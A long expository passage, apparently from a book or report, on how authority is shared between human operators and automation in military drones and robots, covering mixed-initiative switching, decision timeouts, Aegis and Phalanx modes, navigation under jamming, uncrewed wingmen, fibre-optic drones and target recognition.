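Chiou and colleagues, with some of their funding from the British Ministry of Defence, studied mixed initiative on wheeled robots. Their software watches how fast the robot is moving towards its goal. A planner with an idealised map calculates the speed the robot ought to have, s_E, and the software subtracts the actual speed, s_R:

e_t = s_E − s_R

A robot slows down briefly for many harmless reasons, so the software smooths this error over time:

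E_t = 0.06e_t + 0.94E_(t−1)

When the smoothed error exceeds a threshold, control switches from the operator to the robot, or from the robot to the operator. The researchers chose the settings by replaying earlier trials to find values that reproduced the moments when people had switched. For a robot with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, the threshold was about 0.07.

A simple threshold at that value switched control far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced it with overlapping categories of error and added a rule that control does not switch while the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.

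They tested the revised version twice, first in a simulated maze with 16 people and then on a real robot with 12. In the simulation, artificial noise sometimes disrupted the robot's laser scanner, and at other times the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. The real robot searched university offices for stuffed animals that represented disaster victims, with a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. The table gives the average time and number of switches per run.

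| Who could switch control | Simulation: time | Simulation: switches | Real robot: time | Real robot: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 419 s | 10.4 | 328 s | 9.1 |
| Operator or software | 374 s | 13.6 | 350 s | 15.1 |
| Software only | 392 s | 3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Nobody (steering by hand) | not compared | not compared | 366 s | none |

Mixed initiative looks best in the simulation, but this may be because the operators had already learned the course. The operator-only runs came from an experiment seven months earlier with the same people in the same maze. The real-robot trial avoided this problem by rotating the order of the conditions. Operators who controlled the switching themselves were significantly faster there than those who steered by hand throughout. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either.

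The extra switches suggest that the problem was operators and software overriding each other. Operators sometimes drove up to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected that the robot had stopped making progress towards the middle of the room and switched to autonomous driving. The operator switched back, and the cycle could start again. Runs in which the software switched modes more often also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), although this could partly be because the software switched more often for people who were already struggling.

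Panagopoulos and colleagues gave the software more information about the operator. A webcam tracks his head to estimate whether he is attending to the screen, and another program infers from the robot's movement where he is trying to go. If he looks away while the robot is moving under his control, the software takes over. If he appears to be exploring, the software leaves him in control.

Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster site:

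| Average per run | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts over control, counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Switches of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

The differences in conflicts, switches and collisions were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. Control changed hands about every ten seconds under the old version. The new version is clearly better, but it still left roughly one conflict a minute, which might be tolerable on a slow inspection robot but could cause a crash on an aircraft losing height.

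Practice helps to some extent. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports that operators came to trust and understand such a robot better over several sessions. Greater trust makes them more willing to give up control, but it doesn't help the software distinguish a driver who is exploring from one who is stuck, so a crew's trust could grow without any improvement in safety.

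On this evidence, the sensible default for the two soldiers is that the pilot decides when to switch and software steps in only in a short list of emergencies. Even Chiou and colleagues' cautious case for mixed initiative rests largely on emergencies in which the operator cannot switch because he is injured or cut off from the robot.

### Losing track of who has control

A mode error occurs when an operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. A pilot might push the stick to turn the aircraft, unaware that the autopilot is still flying and treats his input as a small correction. Or he might let go of the stick, believing that the autopilot has taken over when it hasn't.

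The Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise show how easily a flexible design can lead to mode errors. Participants supervised several simulated drones. When new imaging jobs arrived, they divided the jobs among the aircraft and then changed the routes to suit. The experimenters could set each task to a higher or lower level of automation. Participants completed both tasks faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. They had reported a fairly light workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Performance was again better when the levels were similar. The researchers attributed the difference to mode errors.

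Separate settings for each function let a designer match each setting to the reliability of the software, but the crew has to remember them all. Ruff and Calhoun also warn that detailed adjustments during a mission could cancel the benefit of the automation. A few standard combinations would be easier to remember. The pilot might have one called "transit", in which software flies and nobody searches, and another called "search", in which software flies within tight limits and both soldiers watch the picture.

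Software can also change modes for the user. *LAMS* (2025) describes a robot arm for which a language model chooses what the joystick will move next. By the third attempt at putting a book away, users needed an average of 3.3 manual switches, 63.7 per cent fewer than with a common fixed grouping of the controls. The user moves the arm throughout and so keeps authority over it. The user presses fewer buttons but still has to know what the joystick currently does, which is easier to lose track of when the mode changes by itself.

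Some researchers want robots to adapt to the operator as well. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines when operators with different levels of experience step in and where they then send the robot. The aim is for robots to infer an operator's expertise and give novices more help and experts more control. When a military crew changes shifts, an aircraft that adapts this way might behave differently for the relief pilot, who would need to be told.

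Automation also tends to hand back control when conditions exceed its limits, which is when a person has the least time to work out what is happening. If ice builds up on the drone, an autopilot can mask the problem by adding power to hold altitude. Once it has no more power to add, it returns an aircraft that is already sinking. A better limit would alert the pilot as soon as level flight needed unusual power.

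The trials of mixed initiative provide little evidence about cases where the operator and the machine are both in difficulty. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, the sensor noise and the operator's extra task occurred in separate parts of the maze, so one of them was always fit to take over. In icy weather, the autopilot may be near its limit while the pilot is busy with the picture. Passing control between them will not help then, so the crew needs a safe holding action, such as a gentle turn towards home.

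### How long to wait for an answer

A robot that needs a decision from a person can stop and wait. When an expert has to choose exactly where to take a measurement, the robots in *MOSAIC* (2026) suspend their own work on the mission until the operator responds. Waiting does little harm if the object of study is a rock, but a drone uses battery charge while it waits, and a truck under observation may drive away.

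In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe problems with handing over decisions in office software they had built about a decade earlier. Each member of their research group had an assistant program called Friday, which could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user to give talks. At first, Friday waited indefinitely after asking its user for a decision, which left colleagues waiting in a meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

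They concluded that how long the machine waits for a person to answer should depend on four things: how good the person's and the machine's decisions are likely to be, how soon the person is likely to answer, how much harm a delay would do, and whether the machine can postpone the deadline. A simple calculation needs only the first three.

Suppose the drone has reached a fork in the road and must take one branch. A human decision is worth 10 points and a machine decision 7. The operator answers after 10 seconds on average, with the same chance of answering in every second that passes (an exponential distribution). A delay of t seconds costs 0.01t² points. If the machine decides after T seconds without an answer, the expected value is

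V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ 0.1e^(−0.1t) (10 − 0.01t²) dt + e^(−0.1T) (7 − 0.01T²)

The integral covers the cases in which the operator answers in time, and the last term covers those in which he does not.

The best T is the point at which waiting a moment longer stops being worthwhile. The operator's chance of answering is 0.1 per second, and his answer would be worth 3 points more than the machine's, so waiting gains an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points per second. The penalty for delay grows at 0.02t points per second, which reaches 0.3 at t = 15, so the best T is 15 seconds.

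| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Machine decides at once | 7.00 |
| Machine decides after 10 seconds | 8.37 |
| Machine decides after 15 seconds | 8.45 |
| Machine decides after 20 seconds | 8.41 |
| Wait without limit | 8.00 |

With a 15-second limit, the operator makes the decision about 78 per cent of the time. An error of five seconds in either direction makes little difference, which is helpful because nobody will know these numbers precisely.

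The operator's speed matters much more. If he takes 20 seconds on average to respond, waiting gains only 0.15 points per second, and the machine should decide after 7.5 seconds. Waiting without limit is then worth 2 points. The machine should therefore wait less time for a busier operator.

Scerri and colleagues proved that if the penalty for delay does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, a machine that was right to ask should never take the decision back. If each second of waiting gained 0.3 points and lost a steady 0.2, waiting would be as worthwhile after a minute as at the start. Time limits make sense when each further second of delay does more harm than the last, as it does when a battery is running down.

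Delaying a decision is often better than having the machine make it immediately. Suppose that after 15 seconds the drone can circle once, which reduces the penalty for further delay to what it was at the start. Leaving aside the penalty already incurred, the expected value from then on is again 8.45, compared with 7 if the machine decides. Circling is therefore worthwhile if its own penalty is less than 1.45 points. In Scerri and colleagues' exponential example, such a pause was most useful when the chance of an answer was neither very low nor very high. Extra time doesn't help if the operator is unconscious or about to answer anyway.

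Scerri and colleagues built the full calculation into Friday, which could then plan sequences such as asking the user, delaying the meeting, asking again and finally deciding. The new version ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of choices about who should decide. They judged these choices consistently sensible, but the test was mild because a mistake risked little more than a badly scheduled meeting.

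### Decisions that should not pass by default

The calculation requires a value for every outcome, which makes it dangerous for weapons. Suppose a wrong machine decision is so serious that the expected value of letting the machine decide is −90 instead of 7. The formula then gives a longer limit of 500 seconds. As long as the loss from delay grows at an increasing rate, the machine should eventually go ahead under the formula, whatever finite value its decision is given.

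The formula also has a problem when the link fails. The chance of an answer drops to zero, so waiting gains nothing and the formula has the machine decide at once. An enemy could cause this by jamming the radio. Deciding at once is acceptable when the choice is between two roads, because either is better than hovering until the battery is flat, but it is a problem for an attack, because the formula leaves out the option of not attacking.

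The assumption that the chance of an answer stays constant over time is also doubtful. An operator examining a picture may be most likely to answer after eight seconds, and one who has not replied in a minute may have been wounded. The model also does not account for how people adapt to a time limit. A crew that knows the machine will decide after 15 seconds may start to leave decisions to it, so that a missing answer no longer means that nobody was available.

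Scerri and colleagues found that Friday's users wanted some rules to hold whatever the result of the calculation, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid particular actions or require Friday to leave a decision to them. Such a constraint is the right way to handle a decision to use force that a commander has reserved for a person. The designer removes the machine from the list of those who may decide, rather than giving its decision a very low score, so the drone does not attack if the person doesn't answer.

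### The modes of Aegis and Phalanx

Warship crews have faced a version of this problem for decades, because an anti-ship missile may leave them only seconds to respond. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its missiles. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes its settings in *Army of None* (2018). In the manual setting, people direct each engagement. Two intermediate settings automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship fires. In the Auto-Special setting, Aegis fires at any track that meets conditions the crew has entered beforehand, unless somebody stops it.

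Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, used against missiles that have got through the outer defences. A crew can operate it manually or put it in an automatic mode, in which it searches for, evaluates and tracks targets, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them.

These are examples of adaptable automation, with the handover made in advance. The captain chooses the mode according to the threat, and the conditions limit what the machine may do. Depending on the setting, the system either waits indefinitely for a person to act or proceeds without waiting, so nobody has to work out a time limit when a missile appears. The crew moves from on the loop to in the loop by changing the setting, so a decision never passes to the machine merely because an operator was slow.

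A crew that chooses a mode in advance depends on the limits built into that mode. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in its automatic target-acquisition mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Jarrett's crew had reason to want a gun that could react without them, but no effective limit kept it from firing towards a friendly ship two or three miles away.

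## Steering and navigation

Most of what military robots do without their operators is routine, such as holding an altitude, following a course and landing. The Defense Science Board found that most of the Pentagon's autonomy was in navigation, and considered navigation the most mature use of a robot's sensors. Developers had given machines "reach", the ability to get to distant places, but had done much less to help people use it.

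Movement was the first task delegated to the machine, partly because engineers can specify it. An altimeter measures the aircraft's height, the pilot enters the height he wants, and software can act on the difference. Judging whether a hangar looks suspicious is harder to specify because no instrument measures it. Engineers also had a precedent in the autopilots of crewed aircraft, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 2014 as an early way of moving part of the operator's work to a machine. According to the magazine, better software and precise satellite guidance made aircraft like the Predator reliable enough for routine operations in the mid-1990s. Remote steering also suffers from delay and jamming, which pilot training cannot fix, so there was a strong need to delegate movement.

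### The remote-control loop

When a pilot steers by camera, the drone takes a picture, compresses it and sends it by radio. The pilot looks at the screen and moves the stick, and the command travels back to the aircraft. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds, including the pilot's reaction time. An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres before the correction takes effect. If a power line first appears on camera at 40 metres, the aircraft hits it before the command arrives. A tracked robot moving at one metre per second would cover only 1.5 metres in that time.

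Distance accounts for some of the delay. A geostationary communications satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down. The picture sent to the pilot and the command he sends back each make that trip. Compression, ground networks and the pilot's reaction time add the rest.

Delay also spoils the corrections themselves, because the pilot reacts to where the aircraft was. A simple model treats him as removing a fixed share k of the visible error x each second, after a delay τ:

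dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

A pilot's corrections overshoot if kτ, the correction rate multiplied by the delay, is greater than about 0.37 (1/e), and they make the error grow if it is greater than about 1.57 (π/2). With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the pilot can remove only about a quarter of the error per second without overshooting. A computer on the aircraft with a delay of 0.02 seconds can correct 75 times as fast. Real aircraft are more complicated, but the model shows why a pilot with a slow link has to make a small correction, wait, and look again.

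Jamming drowns the radio signal in noise. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, which favours the closer transmitter. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong as the pilot's. Directional antennas and changes of frequency help, but the enemy can adapt to them. The Board warned in 2012 that American crews had gained most of their experience in places where nobody challenged them in the air. In 2026, CSIS called the radio link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, and noted that hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can break it too.

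When the steering is moved on board, the vehicle reacts faster and no longer needs the network for every movement.

### From staying level to landing

Engineers build this delegation in layers. Each of the flying layers gives instructions to the one below it.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Rotation and acceleration | Motor speeds or angles of the control surfaces | Ice or damage beyond what the controls can correct |
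| Waypoint flight | Position, height, a list of points | Heading, height and speed to aim for | A mistyped point, or an obstacle missing from the map |
| Take-off and landing | Position relative to the runway, airspeed, height above ground | Flight path, throttle, brakes | Gusts, a blocked runway, a poor position fix |
| Navigation without satellites | Motion sensors, camera pictures, a stored map | An estimated position | Drift, and ground that is featureless or has changed |
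| Obstacle avoidance on land | Laser ranges, camera pictures | Steering and speed | Bushes that resemble rocks, hidden ditches |

A stabilising program typically calculates its correction u from the error e, the difference between, say, the desired bank angle and the measured one:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

In a PID controller, the proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term builds up if an error persists, such as one caused by an off-centre load, and the derivative term damps the movement as the error shrinks. Engineers tune the three constants for an undamaged aircraft, so they may be wrong for a damaged one. Software can sometimes adapt to damage. The Board described a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a scaled-down F-18 stayed under control after losing a wing.

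Waypoint software compares the aircraft's position with the line between two points and sets a heading back to the line. The aircraft will follow that line into a hillside if the crew has entered the wrong height. The software also needs a way to avoid other aircraft. The Board thought that researchers had solved much of that problem in principle by 2012, but engineers still had to make the solutions robust and fit them into existing equipment and organisations.

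Delay in the control link makes a remotely flown aircraft harder to land. Air Force crews in the United States flew Predators over distant countries by satellite, but a separate crew near the runway usually handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which has much less delay. Software on the aircraft can do that crew's flying instead. This helps explain the 30 per cent saving that the Board expected from automatic take-off and landing, although the Board did not break the figure down. It also reported that the Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army only three, but did not say how much of the difference came from automation.

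Automatic takeoff and landing have become routine enough to use on an aircraft's first flight. Anduril's uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A, took off and landed without a pilot operating the controls when it first flew in October 2025, according to Aeronautics Magazine.

### Finding the way without satellites

Waypoint flight depends on knowing where the aircraft is, and most drones get their position from satellite signals. These signals are weak when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. An enemy can also imitate them to give the drone a false position. The Board noted that tall buildings cause errors too.

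Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. The aircraft measures its own acceleration, adds it up to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance. Small errors add up too, so a constant sensor error of a = 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. That is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors slow the growth, but they cost more and weigh more.

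A camera can limit the drift. Software tracks how quickly details on the ground move across the picture and multiplies that rate by the aircraft's height. If the ground directly below appears to move at 0.3 radians per second and the aircraft is 100 metres up, its speed is 30 metres per second. If the height is wrong by 10 per cent, the speed is too, and the estimated position will be off by one kilometre after a ten-kilometre flight. This method still only measures movement from a known starting point.

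The software has to match the picture to a stored map to remove the accumulated error, much as the Leleka crew navigate by the woods they have named. Woods that look alike can mislead software as well as people. Snow can cover the mapped features, shelling can alter them, and cloud can hide them. A false match is worse than no match, because the aircraft then corrects its course in the wrong direction. The Board warned that the probabilistic methods behind many advances in robot mapping were sensitive to noisy sensors and to rare events with serious consequences.

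Designers usually combine all three methods and rely on the inertial sensors between good images. In mid-flight, the pilot's only remaining useful task is to compare the estimated position with what he can see, which he can't do when the link is down.

### Driving across country

Unlike an aircraft, which can avoid nearly every obstacle by climbing a few hundred metres, a ground vehicle has to determine what each obstacle is made of. Laser scanners measure the distance to a surface very well but don't show whether it will bend. The Board gave the example of a vehicle that must tell a bush it can drive over from a rock hidden in weeds, and both from tall weeds growing out of a creek bed. A DARPA programme had made progress on bushes and rocks for large vehicles, but the Board thought that a person looking at the scene still got far more information from it. Dust, smoke and fog can also blind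 laser scanners, and an enemy may be able to detect their beams.

Ditches are hard to detect from a distance because the near edge hides most of the far wall. If a vehicle's camera is two metres above the ground and the ditch is one metre wide, then from d metres away the camera can see only the top 2/d metres of the far wall. At ten metres per second on loose ground, the vehicle needs roughly ten metres to brake. A remote driver whose control loop takes 1.5 seconds needs another 15 metres, so he must recognise the ditch from 25 metres away, when eight centimetres of the wall are visible. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds can wait until 12 metres, when about 17 centimetres are visible. On-board driving makes the problem easier, but the software must still be able to tell a shallow rut from a deep trench.

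In DARPA's 2004 desert race, no driverless vehicle covered even 12 kilometres of a course through the Mojave. A year later, five completed a course of about 212 kilometres. The organisers chose the route and supplied it as a list of points, so the vehicles had to stay on a track and avoid obstacles. In DARPA's later RACER programme, the vehicles had no track to follow. In Texas in 2023, they drove uncrewed for more than 240 kilometres in total over rough country with trees, rocks and creek crossings, at up to 48 kilometres per hour, though people still chose the destinations.

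Field use lags behind these trials. CSIS reports that ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines, but that in 2026 they still depended on a continuous link to an operator. One reason may be that robots still need occasional help, as they did in the trials in the early 2000s in which vehicles drove more than 90 per cent of the distance unaided. A supply robot stuck at the front, unlike one on a test range, risks being attacked by an enemy drone while it waits for help, so even a few interventions per trip make a link necessary.

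### A decision made before take-off

Because links can fail, the crew must delegate lost-link behaviour in advance by deciding what the robot will do on its own if it loses contact. The crew can't revoke this delegation while the link is down, because the robot wouldn't receive the command. Crews once delegated little else in this way. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon's unmanned systems switched to true automation only briefly, in emergencies such as a lost link.

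The two soldiers have to choose how long the drone waits after losing its link and what it does next. If it reacts to every brief dropout, it will keep breaking off its search. If it waits ten seconds, it flies 300 metres without instructions. It can then climb, which may restore the link but may also take it into the icing layer. It can circle, which keeps it near the road but uses up the battery. It can also fly home, but a straight flight may lead an observer to the crew, so the soldiers might choose a meeting point some distance away and walk there.

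To return automatically, a drone also needs to know its position. An enemy who jams the radio is likely to jam satellite navigation as well, and a drone that depends on both may fly to the wrong place. According to CSIS, most systems that lose their link fall out of the sky or drift off course. In 2012 the Board thought the Pentagon made too little use of proven functions, including automatic return, but these had mostly been proven where nobody was jamming.

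The enemy can also exploit a predictable rule. If the drone always turns back when it loses contact, the enemy can protect a road by placing a jammer beside it, without shooting anything down. Letting the drone finish its search alone and bring the pictures back would defeat this tactic, if the crew can wait for the pictures. For attack drones, the equivalent is letting software steer the last stretch towards a target the pilot has chosen.

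A crew can try to maintain the radio link instead of delegating more to the robot. The Board described using vehicles and soldiers as radio relays. It also described small relays from a Navy laboratory that a ground robot could drop behind it as it drove. These small relays won a technology award in 2008 and went on sale, but the Board saw little sign that they had been widely adopted.

### Software in a dogfight

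Close air combat is a harder test of steering than patrolling, because an opponent is trying to make each manoeuvre fail. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning program, written by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none.

The simulation favoured the software. It gave the software the exact position and movement of the opposing aircraft, which a real pilot has to find by eye and radar. The aircraft had only guns, and Heron's program repeatedly took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training. People had chosen the opponent, the weapons and the rules. Within those limits, the software fully controlled the aircraft, including when to shoot, and nobody could be hurt.

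DARPA and the Air Force then tested the work in flight on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights under machine-learning control, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it. DARPA did not publish who won, but said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not need to take the controls during the dogfights.

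The X-62A result is less spectacular but more useful, because the software flew a real aircraft with real sensors under real safety rules. The software handled manoeuvring, while people supervised it, could take control, and made every decision about the flight's purpose. They sat in the aircraft, where there is no radio delay, so the flights tested the software's steering but not remote supervision.

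### Uncrewed wingmen

The United States is trying to build a working force of autonomous, uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that accompany piloted fighters. The Air Force wants 100 to 150 in the first batch and around 1,000 eventually, according to TWZ, a defence news site. Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, reports a goal of 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

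A fighter pilot can direct a drone wingman by choosing its tasks and leaving the flying to its software. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes a test over Nevada on October 21, 2025, in which the pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for the new aircraft. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* describes a further test in February 2026, in which an F-22 pilot had an MQ-20 carry out tasks such as flying a combat patrol and responding to simulated threats. By October an F-22 was controlling one of the new aircraft, the YFQ-44A, according to Singsit (2026) in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. A delay of a second or two matters much less with this kind of control than it would if the pilot flew the drone by stick.

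Weapons tests followed within months. The U.S. Air Force announced in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Because the target was digital, the test showed that the aircraft could launch a missile on command, but not how well it would find and hit a real opponent. On December 2, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the rival aircraft from General Atomics had made a similar launch.

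The Air Force says that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said that they can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot decides to fire and software performs the other steps. But the operator needs a working link to approve each release, so jamming could stop the aircraft from using its weapons even if it can still fly.

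Australia divides the work in much the same way. Before its MQ-28A drone fired an AIM-120 missile, a crewed radar aircraft handed it the target, and the drone then received authority to engage. Officials said people gave the drone high-level commands and did not steer it. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* notes that neither Boeing nor the government has released the full control scheme, so outsiders can't tell what a person could still have stopped in the final moments.

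*Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril stressed the "semiautonomous" piloting of its aircraft on its first flight. The YFQ-48A's debut a year later was described as "fully autonomous". Both labels refer to flying and do not specify who would choose a target.

The programme has adopted one of the Board's 2012 proposals, to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle so that the forces could improve one without replacing the other. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts both for the first production aircraft and for their mission software, according to *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026). Evidence from demanding conditions is still scarce. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the drones' first large exercise, the planned Emerald Flag, as a new opportunity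 to test how they work with crewed aircraft.

### The cable as an alternative

In Ukraine, both armies avoid jamming without delegating any task to the machine by flying drones that unwind a hair-thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio link to jam. It also nearly eliminates delay, since light takes only about half a millisecond to travel down 50 kilometres of fibre and back. The pilot still performs every function, including steering, so each drone needs its own pilot.

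Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a paper from the US Army's centre for lessons learned, lists further advantages. The picture stays sharp until impact, which helps crews tell real vehicles from inflatable decoys. The drones can enter bunkers and tunnels, and many can fly in a small area without interfering with one another's signals. Snagging has been less of a problem than soldiers expected, because a fast drone lays its cable behind it, even through a forest.

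The cable's drawbacks mostly concern mobility. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and a long cable adds drag and makes the drone harder to control. If the drone circles an object, the cable can wrap around it or break. The drone can't wind the cable back in, so it must lay more on the way home, and a 20-kilometre spool allows a round trip to a point only ten kilometres away. This matters little for an attack drone that doesn't return, but a cable would be a poor choice for the two soldiers, who circle over woods and want their aircraft back. Several cables glinting in the sun can also lead the enemy to where they all start.

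The longest fibre-optic control cables on record reach about 50 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). Price now limits their use before length does. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that fibre rose from $4 or $5 a kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30 in 2026, as drone makers competed with AI data centres for it. At $20, the fibre for a 35-kilometre coil costs $700, more than a Starlink satellite terminal. The terminal gives the drone far more range, but it relies on a radio link, which an enemy can try to jam.

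Reports conflict on whether the rising price of cable has led crews to use fewer cable-controlled drones. DroneXL (2026) quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said in May that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that crews used such drones less than before. Yet *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The two accounts cover different forces and months, and a share does not measure the total number of flights. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*, a Ukrainian manufacturer was still complaining of a tenfold price rise. That same month, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) described Russian forces stepping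 up their use of cable-controlled drones. Forces evidently still consider a link that nobody can jam worth the higher price.

Drones steered through fiber-optic cable suit the front line in Ukraine because the line moves slowly. An opinion article, the University of Georgia's *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons*, argues that an army advancing hundreds of miles could not launch thousands of drones that each trail 30 miles of filament, because the filament would soon tangle in the army's own wheels. It argues that cable would be even less practical for a fighter jet with uncrewed wingmen. Those wingmen will have to rely on radio and, when it fails, carry out whatever tasks their operators have delegated to them.

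## Recognising and following a target

A drone that can fly itself along a road still needs someone to find objects on the road. On the two soldiers' aircraft, the camera operator does this, and software that takes over the job has to work from the same picture. Much of the recent progress comes from the war in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone in the last seconds of an attack. Most of this progress is in following an object that a person has already picked. There is less evidence for machines that choose the target themselves, and it is harder to check.

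### Four functions in one picture

Suppose a pale shape appears at the edge of a wood. A machine detects the shape and classifies it as a truck, much as a crew would notice and recognise it. Following the truck means locating it in each new video frame while both the truck and the aircraft move. Choosing it as a target means deciding to attack this truck rather than anything else in view.

The military term "automatic target recognition" covers only the first three, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The word "target" can be confusing here, because software can draw boxes around trucks without deciding to attack them.

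Choosing a target is different because it requires information that the picture doesn't contain. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. A minivan gets the label "minivan" whether it is carrying soldiers or a family. Whoever chooses has to know where the front line runs, what the commander wants and who else is nearby. People can give a machine some of this information in advance as rules.

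### From pixels to a label

Most recognition software of this kind is a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with adjustable constants. Engineers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have marked the objects. After each batch, a training program compares the network's output with the marks and shifts the constants slightly to reduce the error. The network comes to respond to combinations of edges, textures and shapes that were common in the pictures marked "tank", without anyone writing down what a tank looks like.

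In flight, the network turns each video frame into a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. The same calculation often produces both the detection and the classification, which is one reason people treat them as one task. The designer sets a threshold, and the software reports only the boxes that score above it. With a lower threshold, the software detects more of the real vehicles but also mistakes more bushes for vehicles.

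An identification score is easy to misread. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the screen showed a military vehicle's designation and an identification probability of 89 per cent. This means that 89 out of 100 such identifications are correct only if somebody has checked the scores against results in similar surroundings. A network trained on five types of vehicle may also give a high score to a sixth type that resembles one of them.

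Distance makes everything harder. In a simple camera, an object of width W at distance Z covers w pixels:

w = fW/Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a truck seven metres long, seen from the side, covers 70 pixels at 100 metres, 14 at 500 metres and seven at one kilometre. Seven pixels may be enough to detect an object but are unlikely to be enough to tell a truck from a tank. A zoom lens increases f but narrows the view, so the drone takes longer to search the road.

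CSIS found that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both could be right, since cameras and lenses differ so much.

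Software can also rearrange the formula to estimate distance from the object's known size. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes recognition software for drones, describes this method in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). With this method, a wrong label also produces a wrong position. If the software labels a 3.5-metre car as a seven-metre truck, it will place the car twice as far away as it is. Scaleout's software averages many estimates, giving more weight to high-scoring ones, and the company reports errors of one to two metres in field tests. Averaging reduces jitter but doesn't correct a label that is wrong in every frame.

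Following a target can be simpler than classifying it. A basic tracker stores the part of the image around the object and searches the next frame for the closest match, without needing to identify the object. At 30 frames per second, a truck driving at 60 kilometres per hour moves about half a metre between frames, so the search area is small. Tracking becomes harder when the truck turns or disappears behind trees. If Scaleout's drone loses the target, it flies to the last known position and scans until it detects the target again. This should work well on a road with one truck, but in a convoy the drone could start following the wrong one.

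### Smoke, decoys and unfamiliar ground

Smoke and fog blur the edges and reduce the contrast that the network's constants respond to. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models" during a test in Sweden. Thermal cameras help in the dark, but CSIS notes that fog, rain and snow can degrade infrared sensors too.

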